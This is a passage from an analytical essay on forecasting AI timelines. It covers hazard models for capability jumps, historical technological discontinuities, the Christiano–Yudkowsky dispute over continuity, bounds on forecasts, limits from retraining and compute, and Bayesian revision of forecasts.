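A forecaster can also combine the two by adding a small chance of a jump to the gradual path, so that the trigger arrives by whichever route comes first. The table shows the chance that the trigger arrives in each year, given that it hasn't arrived earlier.

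| Year | Constant 15% hazard | Gradual path | Gradual path plus 5% hazard of a jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | Under 0.1% | 5% |
| 2 | 15% | 1% | 6% |
| 3 | 15% | 9% | 13% |
| 4 | 15% | 32% | 35% |
| 5 | 15% | 61% | 63% |

Adding the jump lowers the median only from 4.3 to 4.0 years, but it raises the chance of arrival within two years from 1% to 11%. A government that needs two years to prepare would miss most of this effect if it looked only at the median.

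This version suits a forecaster who thinks either route could lead to the trigger. Someone who is unsure whether current methods can reach it might give 70% to a world where they can and 30% to a world where only a new method can. The overall forecast is then the weighted average of the forecasts for the two worlds.

A jump may also cover only part of the distance to the trigger. If the trigger is four years away and a new method is worth two years of progress, the wait falls to two years. The same jump reaches the trigger only when two years or less remain. An abrupt arrival therefore becomes more likely as AI improves, even if jumps don't get larger or more frequent.

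To convert a probability over several years into a hazard, forecasters must assume how the hazard changes over time. If it is constant, Erdil's 10–20% over three years is about 3.5–7% a year, and a 50% chance over the same period is about 21% a year. A constant 21% would misrepresent Kokotajlo's view, because he told Patel that full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not in 2027 alone.

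### How often technologies jump

The research group AI Impacts looked for past jumps in 38 trends to help set expectations about AI (*Discontinuous progress investigation*, 2015, last substantially updated in 2020). The researchers started from about ninety suggestions of possibly abrupt change (method described in AI Impacts, 2019). For each trend, they gathered historical data, estimated the past rate of progress and calculated how many years early each advance came. For example, if a quantity stood at 600 and was rising by 2 a year, a reading of 800 five years later would represent 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

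*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) found jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate in 20 of the trends, and to at least a hundred years in 15. It called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to make the break convincing. Twelve trends (32%) had a robust jump of at least a century, and ten events caused all of these jumps.

The largest jumps that AI Impacts measured include the first transatlantic telegraph cable, worth about 2,000 years of progress in message speed, and nuclear weapons, worth about 7,000 years in explosive energy per unit of weight. It found no such jump in AI. Chess programs made no jump of even ten years between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the image-recognition system that helped start the deep-learning boom in 2012, did not make one either, though AI Impacts had only two years of earlier results to compare it with.

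The 32% is more like an upper limit than an average, because the researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* found a "big" jump in 12 of 50 technologies, and its author guessed that a third of those, or 8% of the total, would pass AI Impacts' stricter test.

The annual hazard these figures imply for AI depends on whether jumps come with the passage of time or with each new attempt. AI Impacts found about 0.001 large, robust jumps per trend per year, which suggests an annual hazard of 0.1%. But 1.4% of new data points were such jumps. If an AI indicator sets eight new records a year and each has a 1.4% chance of being a jump, the annual hazard is about 11%, roughly a hundred times higher.

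Both figures are too high for an ordinary technology because of how the trends were selected. But they count only jumps worth a century or more of progress. If the trigger is three years away, a jump worth three years would be enough to reach it, and AI Impacts would not count a jump that small even as moderate.

The number of jumps also depends on the growth curve researchers assume. Between 1637 and 1876, the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships made eleven jumps of at least ten years' progress if the researchers assumed linear or exponential growth, and none if they assumed hyperbolic growth. Forecasters face the same choice with AI time horizons, where a sudden departure from an exponential trend may be ordinary progress on a superexponential one.

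In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts put the default chance of a jump quite low. It considered arguments that AGI would be different from other technologies and found them uncompelling, "but not decisively so".

### The jump from reasoning models

A smaller example has since occurred in AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had accelerated on three of the measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's 50% time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The best predictions came from fitting one straight line to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and another to other models. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump followed by a trend two to three times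 as steep.

The fourth measure, based on a coding benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. The benchmark allows each model only five attempts and no outside tools, and it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models appeared. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, so the acceleration may be limited to tasks that computers can check.

The new slope mattered more than the jump for dating a distant trigger. Epoch AI calculated in September 2026 that the best score on its index had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 a year for non-reasoning models. A threshold 28 points away is almost five years off at the old rate and two at the new one. A forecaster who had allowed for a jump but kept the old slope would still have predicted a date far too late. Progress also sped up after some of the historical jumps. Airspeed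 records rose by 16 miles per hour a year before the Fairey Delta 2's record in 1956 and by 129 a year afterwards. A model of jumps should therefore allow the slope to change too.

Reasoning models were not a discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard, since even a ten-year jump at 6 points a year would have required a gain of 60 points at once. But they made a forecast based on the earlier trend badly wrong.

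Dating such a change is difficult even in hindsight. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024 on Epoch's own index and to October 2024 on METR's time horizons. The first reasoning models, the supposed cause, came out in September, five months after the earlier date.

Recognising a jump as it happens is harder still. Mythos was roughly on trend on Epoch's index, but on Anthropic's own version it represented about six months of progress in two. Todd considered four explanations, which lead to different forecasts:

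- The result was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up. The trend would stay the same.
- Anthropic had increased training compute unusually fast. That would bring some future progress forward, but the company could not keep it up.
- AI was learning general skills for long tasks. Progress on those tasks would keep accelerating.
- AI was making Anthropic's researchers much more productive, so the feedback had begun.

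Todd thought the first two explanations were the most plausible. He cited Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that AI had made researchers about 1.6 times as productive, but calculated that this would speed up overall progress by a factor of only about 1.2, whereas explaining Mythos seemed to require a factor of three. He concluded that one model could not settle the question and that the next one or two releases would be more informative. METR's estimate in November that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled makes feedback a better explanation for the later models than it was for Mythos.

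### Setting a hazard without a path

When there is no trend to follow, a forecaster can still set a hazard from very general knowledge. Tom Davidson, in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, called the result a semi-informative prior. He imagined someone who had lived in isolation since 1956, when AI research became a field. This person knows that people are trying to build human-level AI, how much effort they have made, and that they have not succeeded, but knows nothing about what AI can do.

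Davidson chose the chance of success in the first year by comparing AI with other ambitious research goals, and he favoured about 1 in 300. After *n* years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is

1 / (300 + *n*).

After 65 years, the annual chance of success is 1 in 365, which gives about a 4% chance of success over the following 16 years, by the end of 2036. Counting research effort or computing power instead of years gives a higher figure, because both have grown quickly. Davidson's overall estimate was about 8% by 2036.

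The method doesn't depend on a theory of how AI will improve, so it cannot be wrong about the path. But it uses almost none of the evidence that forecasters now have. It would produce the same forecast whether AI in 2026 could barely write a sentence or could do most of its developers' coding. It is probably most useful today for estimating the part of the forecast that trends leave out, such as the 5% annual chance of a jump in the mixed model.

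### The dispute over continuity

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky have long disagreed about how much weight to give a jump. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano argued that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will build a slightly weaker one that is already very valuable. With many companies competing, few large and easy improvements would go unused for long. He expected a complete four-year period in which world output doubles before the first one-year period in which it does. Takeoff could still be very fast by ordinary standards. For a given date of superintelligence, his view implies that AI will have larger effects beforehand, so the early milestones should arrive sooner.

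Yudkowsky thinks a crucial insight could make AI work where slightly weaker versions fail. He points to human evolution, in which fairly modest changes to the brain separated apes from people who could build rockets. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build technology, whereas AI companies are trying to make each version more useful. When they debated Christiano's essay in 2021, they started from a passage in which he said the main disagreement was about what happens before superintelligence.

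They also disagreed about past cases. In a later conversation between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano said that Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump made by AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion Go player in 2016. He asked whether neural networks would be noticeable on a graph of the strength of chess programs. AI Impacts' chess data support him, though AI Impacts counted a jump only if it equaled at least ten years of progress.

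Yudkowsky doubts that trends in ships and bridges are relevant at all. Whether a powerful algorithm exists is a fact about computer science, and he sees no reason why ships would have developed differently in a world without it. He is right that we cannot learn which algorithms exist by studying old ships, but their history gives some idea of how often people trying to improve a technology make a great leap. That is a reasonable starting point for a forecaster who knows little else. If, as he thinks, trends cannot show how close the crucial insight is, forecasters have no good way to predict its date and can only assign it a hazard rate.

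By late 2026, Christiano's timelines were much shorter. In November, he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. In a 2023 interview, he had given 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040 for a milestone that is not strictly comparable. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026) quotes him as saying that the most obvious error in his predictions was expecting slower progress.

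But Christiano has not adopted Yudkowsky's view of jumps. He expects AI development to become increasingly automated and the automation to increase the amount and quality of research, in a gradual feedback loop. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, said that recent months had brought roughly what he would expect to see shortly before something very bad. In the same lectures he said that no quantitative model or reference class could give the probability of an AI takeover.

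In a September 2026 post, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien look back on a year in which companies discovered abilities they had not planned and the public learned of serious incidents months late. Christiano's view is compatible with both these threshold effects and the late disclosures. Yudkowsky and Christiano still differ on whether there will be intermediate stages to watch, but even on Christiano's forecast, continuous progress can leave as little as a year to act on them.

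### Fire alarms

Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* is mainly about how people react to warnings, so he could be right even if progress is smooth. He cites an experiment in which smoke entered a room. Most people who were alone reported it, but few did when the others in the room ignored it. In his account, a fire alarm works because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving.

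He argued that no event would do the same for AGI, and that experts would go on disagreeing until very late. Even inventors can misjudge how close they are. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he flew two years later.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied in 2021 that people often do act on disputed risks as evidence builds up, without a single signal that settles the matter. To make this easier, Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments agree in advance on observable triggers for reassessing their plans, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks or automating more than half of AI research. An agreed trigger could give officials some of the social permission to act that a fire alarm gives, if companies disclose the relevant information in time.

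Events in late 2026 partly support each side. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano said that many people took October's surge of AI advances in mathematics as an "extremely alarming warning shot" and asked what would happen if machine learning followed. After METR's report on Anthropic in November, several forecasters shortened their timelines at once. Zvi complained that they should have done so months earlier, since the companies had already been describing the same acceleration. They had waited for a respected outside body to confirm it, which fits Yudkowsky's account of how people behave. But the report did serve as a shared signal, which Yudkowsky had thought would not come. Forecasters still disagreed three weeks later, when Erdil gave his 10–20% and a median of 2040 for full automation.

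### What forecasters can time

| Source of abruptness | What a forecaster can estimate | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Capability jump | A rough annual hazard | When the next jump will come and how large it will be |
| Threshold effect | When an indicator will reach a given level | Which level produces the effect |
| Late disclosure | The public trend, shifted earlier by the usual delay | What has happened since the last disclosure |
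| Feedback | When it will start, if the path there is gradual | How long the later stages will take |

A forecaster who uses a mixed model should separately publish the date from the gradual path and the annual hazard of a jump. If the indicator stalls, the date should move later, but the chance that a different method causes a jump may not change. A single median combines the two estimates, so a reader could wrongly take a stalled indicator as proof that the trigger is far away.

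## Setting bounds on the forecast

A hard limit rules out some outcomes altogether, provided its assumptions hold. A percentile leaves some probability on either side, so a forecaster whose 90th percentile is April 2030 still sees a 10% chance of a later date. A judgemental adjustment changes the probabilities for a reason the forecaster can state but not measure, such as the likelihood of mistakes in the model. Readers often mistake percentiles and adjustments for hard limits.

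### Limits that follow from logic

Suppose a forecaster thinks each of three steps is 60% likely but knows nothing about how they depend on each other. The chance that all three succeed is at most 60%, because it can't be higher than the chance of any one step. It reaches 60% if the steps always succeed or fail together. It could also be zero. Each step fails in 40% of futures, and because three times 40% is more than 100%, the failures could be spread so that at least one step fails in every future.

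For *n* steps with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance that all of them happen lies between

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) and the smallest of the probabilities.

| Steps | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three at 60% | 0% | 22% | 60% |
| Three at 90% | 70% | 73% | 90% |
| Ten at 90% | 0% | 35% | 90% |
| Ten at 95% | 50% | 60% | 95% |

The limits are narrow only when there are few steps and each is nearly certain. If earlier successes never make a later step less likely, the lower limit rises, and the chance of all three 60% steps is at least 22%. That assumption would be reasonable if the main shared factor were the difficulty of AI research, but less so if an early trigger left companies short of chips for the later stages. A forecaster who has properly conditioned each estimate on the earlier steps doesn't need these limits, because the product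 of the estimates is exactly the chance that all the steps succeed.

Definitions can also limit a forecast. Under the December 2025 definitions, a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) must pass the test for an Automated Coder (AC), so SAR can't arrive before AC. Someone who gives AC a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 would contradict themselves by giving SAR more than 60% by then.

Unknown dependence matters just as much when forecasters add waiting times. In the earlier example of two exponential waits with medians of two years each, the median total was 4 years if the waits moved together and 4.8 if they were independent. If the forecaster knows nothing about their dependence, the median total could be anywhere from 2 to 8 years, and the chance of a total under four years anywhere from 0 to 75%. The extremes require rather contrived patterns of dependence, but even good estimates of both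 medians put only loose limits on the date of the last stage.

### A cap and a floor on take-off

In August 2026, Brendan Halstead adjusted the AI Futures Model's estimates of the time from AC to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). He thought take-offs of more than five years would be "quite unlikely" if the model included AI's effect on chip design and production. For each simulation, he drew a maximum length at random from four equally likely options (no limit, ten years, five years and two years) and shortened any take-off that exceeded it.

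He also worried that the model omits steps in real AI research that must happen one after another. This omission would mainly affect very short take-offs, so in a random quarter of the simulations he lengthened any take-off of less than six months to six months.

The table applies both adjustments to an invented set of simulations with a median take-off of two years.

| Take-off length | Before | After |
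|---|---|---|
| Less than 6 months | 20% | 15% |
| More than 2 years | 50% | 37.5% |
| More than 5 years | 30% | 15% |
| More than 10 years | 15% | About 4% |

The median is still two years. Although Halstead used a "maximum", the adjustment rules nothing out, because a quarter of the simulations have no cap. It halves the probability of take-offs longer than five years, so if the model had originally given them 30%, they would still have 15%, which seems high for something "quite unlikely". The floor has even less effect, since three-quarters of the very short take-offs are unchanged.

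The three caps, the equal odds and the 25% are judgements, but Halstead published them separately from the model's output. A reader who thinks new chip factories will take years to build can therefore drop the two-year cap and keep everything else.

### Allowing for errors in the model

Halstead cut the model's chances of AC from 70% to 60% by January 2030, and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035. He thought that AI's poor judgement or unreliable behaviour might hold back coding automation even as its technical skill grew. He also allowed for unknown errors, which he thought should move the median later. Other considerations pointed towards earlier dates. He expected more spending on data centres than the model assumed, and early results from P-Zero Research suggested that Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' research taste on tasks with checkable answers.

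The cuts could reflect a mixture of two cases. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the model is roughly right and a 20% chance that it is badly wrong. If AC has only a 20% chance of arriving by January 2030 when the model is wrong, the overall chance is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%. If AC has a 40% chance of arriving by January 2035 when the model is wrong, the overall chance is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%. Halstead didn't give such a breakdown, and others would fit equally well. For example, the results are the same if the model has a one-in-three chance of being badly wrong, and AC in that case has a 40% chance of arriving by the first date and a 60% chance by the second.

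The adjustment affects the tail most. It raises the chance that AC has not arrived by January 2030 from 30% to 40%, but roughly doubles the chance that it has not arrived by January 2035.

Halstead then reweighted the simulations to match his new AC dates. If 70% of them reach AC by January 2030 and he wants 60%, each simulation that reaches it by then gets 0.86 times its former weight, and each of the others gets 1.33 times. Reweighting preserves any relationship between the trigger's date and the later stages. Moving every AC date back by a year or two would have placed take-offs in years with a different chip supply from the one used to simulate them.

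Eli Lifland had some evidence that such adjustments help. The original *AI 2027* model put the superhuman coder in December 2028, but he chose 2030 to allow for unknown problems. In August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate. He lengthened his new forecast for the same reason, but by less, because the group had tested the new model more thoroughly. One success is weak support for always adjusting in the same direction. Unknown errors can also make a forecast too late, and in November METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration was higher than almost all of even the fastest August distribution.

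### The time needed to retrain

When a company finds a better way to train AI, it has to train a new model before it can benefit fully. Earlier versions of the AI Futures Model ignored this delay. In August the AI Futures Project began simulating the leading model's training run, which made the forecast take-off somewhat slower and very fast take-offs less likely.

Training time matters most when the rest of the cycle is fast. If the research for each new generation takes two years, a three-month training run lengthens the cycle by an eighth. If AI has cut the research to one month, the same training run makes the cycle four times as long as the research alone.

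Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025), a rough research note, examines whether the need to retrain could stop progress from accelerating. Its central assumption is that, without retraining, software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of improvement doubles, which corresponds to an *r* of 1.25 in the simple case described earlier. With retraining, companies can use one further doubling to train an equally capable AI in half the time, instead of training a better one, so it takes six doublings to double the pace of the whole cycle. Progress still accelerates, but about 20% more slowly. In an extreme case where one doubling would be enough without retraining, retraining raises the number to two.

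The note also includes a spreadsheet model in which retraining causes much longer delays. The next table shows how long software efficiency takes to become infinite in that model. Infinite efficiency isn't possible in reality, but it is a convenient marker for the end of the acceleration. The rows with faster acceleration also start with faster doublings.

| Doublings before the pace doubles | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
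|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

The two calculations differ because they treat the trigger differently. In the first, automation comes gradually, and companies have already shortened their training runs by the time AI does all the research. In the spreadsheet, companies automate research suddenly, while a training run still takes about three months. An abrupt trigger would therefore give people less warning but make retraining a bigger obstacle to further progress.

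With 100-day training runs, Forethought thinks the acceleration is unlikely to finish within ten months. It could finish sooner, because companies might have much shorter runs by then and can make some improvements without retraining from scratch, including better tools, fine-tuning and more efficient ways to run a model. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, also find possible ways around both long training runs and expensive experiments. But Forethought assumes that companies can shorten a run by spreading the work over more chips. If they can't, retraining could slow progress far more.

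### Experiments, chips and power

The minimum length of take-off depends on how long each experiment takes and how many must happen in sequence. If each takes a week and 26 must run one after another, take-off lasts at least six months. If an AI with better research taste needs only five, the minimum falls to five weeks. Companies can measure how long their experiments take, but nobody knows how many a superhuman researcher would need.

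Chip supply gives a firmer limit on take-offs driven mainly by more hardware. If the supply grows 3.3-fold a year, it grows about 1.8-fold in six months, so a thousandfold increase in effective compute in that time would require a 550-fold improvement in software. Chip production can therefore rule out a six-month take-off of this kind, but not one driven by software. Eth and Davidson argue that progress could become extremely fast without any additional chips.

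If AI labour could not replace experiments, a shortage of chips would also rule out a fast software take-off. But the evidence on how far AI labour can replace them is too weak to set a firm limit.

Electricity works in a similar way. A company with no spare power can't run more chips, but it can do more with the same power by replacing old chips with more efficient ones or by improving its software.

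Growth in the computation used for training may also slow soon, as training runs reach a limit on their length. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that the computation used to train leading models has grown 4.8-fold a year, partly because runs have become longer. If every run lasted one year, growth would be only 3.2-fold. Epoch AI projects that runs will reach that length around March 2029, with a 90% interval from February 2028 to November 2030. After that, a tenfold increase would take about 24 months instead of 18. The interval covers uncertainty in fitting the past trends and assumes that they continue. During a take-off, companies would also have a strong reason to choose shorter runs, since a year-long run would delay every improvement that depended on it.

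Software efficiency may have a limit. The distance to that limit is one of the inputs to Davidson and Houlden's take-off model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* The limit determines how far AI can improve on a fixed number of chips, but it doesn't set a minimum time for reaching it.

A shortage of data could slow either AI research or the stages after it. Forethought expects a slowdown once AI surpasses human experts, because AI will then have to produce better training data than any that exist (*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*). Forethought considers this possible, since reinforcement learning can already produce data of superhuman quality. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that people with long timelines usually expect the problem to be collecting data in fields outside AI research. That would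 delay TED-AI even if SAR arrived on schedule, so a forecaster who accepts the argument should set a minimum only for the time between SAR and TED-AI.

### Where the forecasters disagree

The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* gave three distributions for the arrival of AC.

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
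| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |

The forecasts' 10th percentiles are within five months of each other, their medians span just over two years, and their 90th percentiles span forty years. The forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown, so none of the late dates reflects expected regulation.

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's 10th percentiles are close partly because AC hadn't arrived by August 2026, so an early 10th percentile had to fall in the next few months. Measured from August, Lifland's 10th percentile is about twice as far away as Kokotajlo's, but his 90th percentile is about 12 times as far away, so they disagree much more about late dates even in relative terms.

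Early dates mostly come from simulations in which recent trends continue, and the three forecasters use the same model of those trends. Late dates depend on what happens if those trends stop. Kokotajlo largely kept the model's result and became slightly more confident because his three methods agreed. The other two forecasters gave more weight to the chance that the model was wrong.

Slower growth in resources then lengthens the forecast's late tail. The AI Futures Project explained in a reply to a reader that the forecast may become less certain if AC starts to look further away, because computing power and human labour grow more slowly in later years. In Kwa's simpler model, computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, and growth eventually falls to 1.25-fold in 2058. A tenfold increase takes about 2.4 years at the first rate and more than ten at the second. If AC needs slightly more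 computing power than expected, a late forecast date therefore moves by years, rather than the months by which an early date would move.

The three forecasters' agreement on the early end is weak evidence that it is right, because they all relied on the same model. Their disagreement on the late end at least shows readers that the answer depends on judgement.

### How a wide interval can be too narrow

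A simulation reflects uncertainty only about the inputs it varies. Changing a fixed input shows how much uncertainty the interval might leave out.

Kwa varied how much effective compute must grow to raise the automated share of AI research from 50% to 73%, with a range of about 4.5-fold to 67-fold. But he fixed the initial growth in software efficiency at fivefold a year, though he named the measurement of algorithmic progress as one of the two main uncertainties about timelines.

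The table uses a simplified version of his model to show how changing this number affects the date when AI can do 99% of research tasks. It assumes that AI could do 37.5% (the middle of Kwa's range) of those tasks at the start of 2026, and that effective compute keeps growing at its initial rate.

| Annual growth in software efficiency | Automation needs little extra compute | Automation needs much extra compute |
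|---|---|---|
| Fivefold (Kwa's value) | December 2028 | May 2034 |
| Threefold | September 2029 | June 2036 |
| Tenfold | May 2028 | July 2032 |

With software growth fixed, the interval is about five and a half years wide. If growth could be anywhere from threefold to tenfold, both of which are estimates cited earlier, the interval is about eight years wide. Some of this extra width may be misleading. If software has improved more slowly than Kwa assumed, AI has reached its present level of automation with less growth in effective compute, so further automation may also need less.

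In the AI Futures Model, changing the assumption about superexponential time horizons can move AC by decades. Epoch AI also recommends that users of GATE, its model of AI automation and the economy, test surprising results by changing the inputs slightly and seeing whether the result changes a lot, because GATE's calculations can fail for some settings. Epoch AI considers GATE useful for general patterns but its numerical predictions much less reliable.

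Forecasters can make the same mistake without a simulation. In January 2026, Cotra expected METR's longest 50% time horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th-to-80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In March she wrote that her software forecasts already felt much too conservative. METR had just estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's interval for one existing model was wider than Cotra's range for the end of the year, although hers was a 60% interval and should therefore be narrower.

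### Ranges of probabilities

When a forecast depends on assumptions that the evidence can't settle, the forecaster can keep every distribution that seems reasonable, instead of choosing one, and report the lowest and highest probabilities they give. Philosophers and statisticians call these ranges imprecise probabilities.

In the three August forecasts, for example, the probability of AC by January 2030 was 50% for Lifland, 60% for Halstead and slightly below 90% for Kokotajlo, an average of about 66%. A government that would act on any probability above 30% can act without deciding whom to believe. If it would act only above 70%, its decision depends on whom it believes, and the average alone doesn't show this.

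Multiplying the ends of each stage's range can make forecasters seem to disagree more than they do. Suppose one forecaster gives a 50% chance of AC by some date and a 60% chance of TED-AI within two years of AC, while another gives 90% and 30%. Their forecasts for both stages happening are 30% and 27%. Multiplying the two lowest values and then the two highest instead gives a range of 15–54%.

Critics object that when the two ends of a range support different decisions, people still need a rule for choosing between them, such as using the average or preparing for the worst case. Choosing the ends can also be as arbitrary as choosing a single number. A very wide range is hard to prove wrong, and if it includes probabilities of both 0 and 1, no ordinary evidence can narrow it.

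A range is easier to test when each end is tied to a stated assumption. In the simplified version of Kwa's model, the June 2036 date requires both threefold software growth and a large increase in effective compute for each step in automation. Good evidence that software efficiency was growing fivefold would move that end two years earlier.

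## Revising as time passes and routine evidence comes in

A forecaster who learns something new should raise the probability of the hypotheses that made it more likely. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × P(evidence | first hypothesis) / P(evidence | second hypothesis).

Suppose a forecaster gives even odds that the trigger will arrive by the end of 2028, then sees a benchmark result that is twice as likely if the trigger will arrive by then as if it won't. The odds become 2 to 1, a probability of 67%.

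### Evidence about one stage or several

In a stage model, each hypothesis specifies a date for the trigger and a length for every later stage. Evidence about only the trigger shifts all the later dates by about the same amount and doesn't change the durations. For example, in April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its medians for both AC and TED-AI about a year and a half earlier, mainly because of progress in coding. Other evidence is only about the later stages. If engineers found that each new model would still take months to train once AI did all the research, forecasters should expect a longer take-off but barely change their date for the trigger.

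Evidence can also change estimates of both the trigger date and the length of take-off when the two share a cause. Suppose AI research is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, there is a 60% chance of the trigger by the end of 2028 and a 50% chance that take-off then lasts less than a year. If it is hard, the chances are 20% and 10%. A coding result that is twice as likely in the easy case raises the probability of that case from 50% to 67%. The chance of the trigger by the end of 2028 then rises from 40% to 47%, and the chance of a take-off shorter than a year rises from 30% to 37%, even though the result is not direct evidence about take-off.

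Evidence about a later stage can also change the forecast for an earlier one. P-Zero's early results on research taste, a skill that matters most after coding is automated, led Halstead to expect AC sooner as well. If human-level taste was closer than he had thought, human-level coding probably was too. The same results led Lifland to raise his setting for how quickly AI's taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3. The AI Futures Project explained that Kokotajlo left his at 3 because it was already higher than the others'.

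### When the trigger hasn't arrived

The passage of time is also evidence. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to a "near" world, where the trigger has a 40% chance of arriving in any year if it hasn't already, and a "far" world, where the chance is 5%. The forecaster's overall chance for the first year is the average of the two, 22.5%.

The probability of two years passing without the trigger is 0.6² = 36% in the near world and 0.95² ≈ 90% in the far world. The near world's share therefore falls to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.9025), or about 29%, and the chance of the trigger coming in the next year falls to about 15%.

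| Years without the trigger | Probability of the near world | Chance of the trigger in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 22.5% |
| 1 | 39% | 18.5% |
| 2 | 29% | 15% |
| 5 | 9% | 8% |

The hazard within each world is constant, so the forecast falls only because the forecaster is learning which world is more likely. Over the two years, the median wait rises from 3.5 to 7.2 years, but it would have stayed the same with a single known hazard.

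On a gradual path, the same two years are much weaker evidence. Suppose an indicator should reach the trigger after 4.3 years in the near world, with a standard deviation of one year, and after ten years in the far world. Two years without the trigger are then 99% likely in the near world and practically certain in the far one, so the near world's probability falls only from 50% to 49.7%. The forecaster should instead look at the indicator, which by then should have covered almost half the distance to the trigger in the near world but only a fifth in the far one. The trigger's absence matters once it is overdue. After five years without it, the near world's probability would be down to 19%.

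In their August 2026 forecasts, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead all gave AC a chance of 10% or less of arriving by the start of January 2027, so its absence then would do little to show which of them was right. Lifland gave a 50% chance that AC would still not have arrived by January 2030, while Kokotajlo gave only slightly more than 10%, so its absence at that point would shift the odds almost fivefold from Kokotajlo's forecast towards Lifland's.

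All this assumes that outsiders would know if the trigger had arrived. If there were a 50% chance that a company reaching the trigger would hide it for the whole two years, then with the earlier 40% and 5% hazards, public silence would be 68% likely in the near world and 95% likely in the far one. The near world's probability would fall only to 42%, and the forecaster should give a 23% chance that the trigger has already arrived.

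A known disclosure delay is easier to handle. If companies always disclose the trigger after six months, then after two years of silence we can conclude only that it hadn't arrived in the first 18 months, and the probability of the near world falls to 33% instead of 29%. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the safety organisation Redwood Research, expected Anthropic's prediction to be clearly wrong by mid-2027, but warned that the public might not know until later if companies were slow to release their strongest AIs. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes a similar problem with measuring the pace of progress. Someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably see one step up at Mythos and no other change, while the unreleased models showed a continuing acceleration.

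### Why forecasters shouldn't be able to predict their revisions

A forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. A forecaster who expects to give a higher probability next month should therefore give a higher one now.

In the example with the two hazards, the trigger has about a 37% chance of arriving within two years. There is a 22.5% chance that it arrives in the first year, which would raise the probability to 100%, and a 77.5% chance that it doesn't, which would lower the probability to 18.5% for the remaining year. The weighted average is still about 37%. The forecaster can predict that the estimate will *probably* fall, but the less likely rise would be much larger, so the expected change is zero.

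This rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, such as AC by the end of 2028, but not to medians, which can drift later during quiet years even if the forecaster makes no mistakes. A series of successively later medians therefore doesn't by itself show that someone has been updating badly.

The rule also implies that if one answer to a question would count against a hypothesis, the opposite answer must count in its favour. The AI Futures Project used this reasoning in April when it gave a little weight to company researchers who expected automated AI research soon. If nobody at the companies had thought AC possible by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some people there did had to be some evidence for it. The evidence is weak because some of them would probably have thought so even if it were false.

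Kokotajlo seems to have broken the rule in December 2025. He kept his model's median for AC but wrote in the AI Futures Project's announcement that he had private information pointing to shorter timelines and expected his next update to go in that direction. In April his median moved about 18 months earlier. He may have needed more time to work out what the information implied, whereas the rule assumes that people think instantly. Still, by Kokotajlo's own judgment, a reader in December could have improved on his published median by moving it somewhat earlier.

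Longer runs of revisions in one direction are also suspicious. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists Lifland's and Kokotajlo's past medians for AGI. Lifland's moved earlier five times in a row, from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. Kokotajlo's moved later four times between January 2025 and January 2026, from 2027 to December 2030. Anyone who extrapolated Kokotajlo's run would have been wrong in April 2026, when his median moved earlier again.

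The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin developed a more formal test, which compares how much a probability moves with how much uncertainty the movement removes. For a series of probabilities p₀, p₁, …, pₙ for the same event,

movement = (p₁ − p₀)² + … + (pₙ − pₙ₋₁)²

uncertainty removed = p₀(1 − p₀) − pₙ(1 − pₙ).

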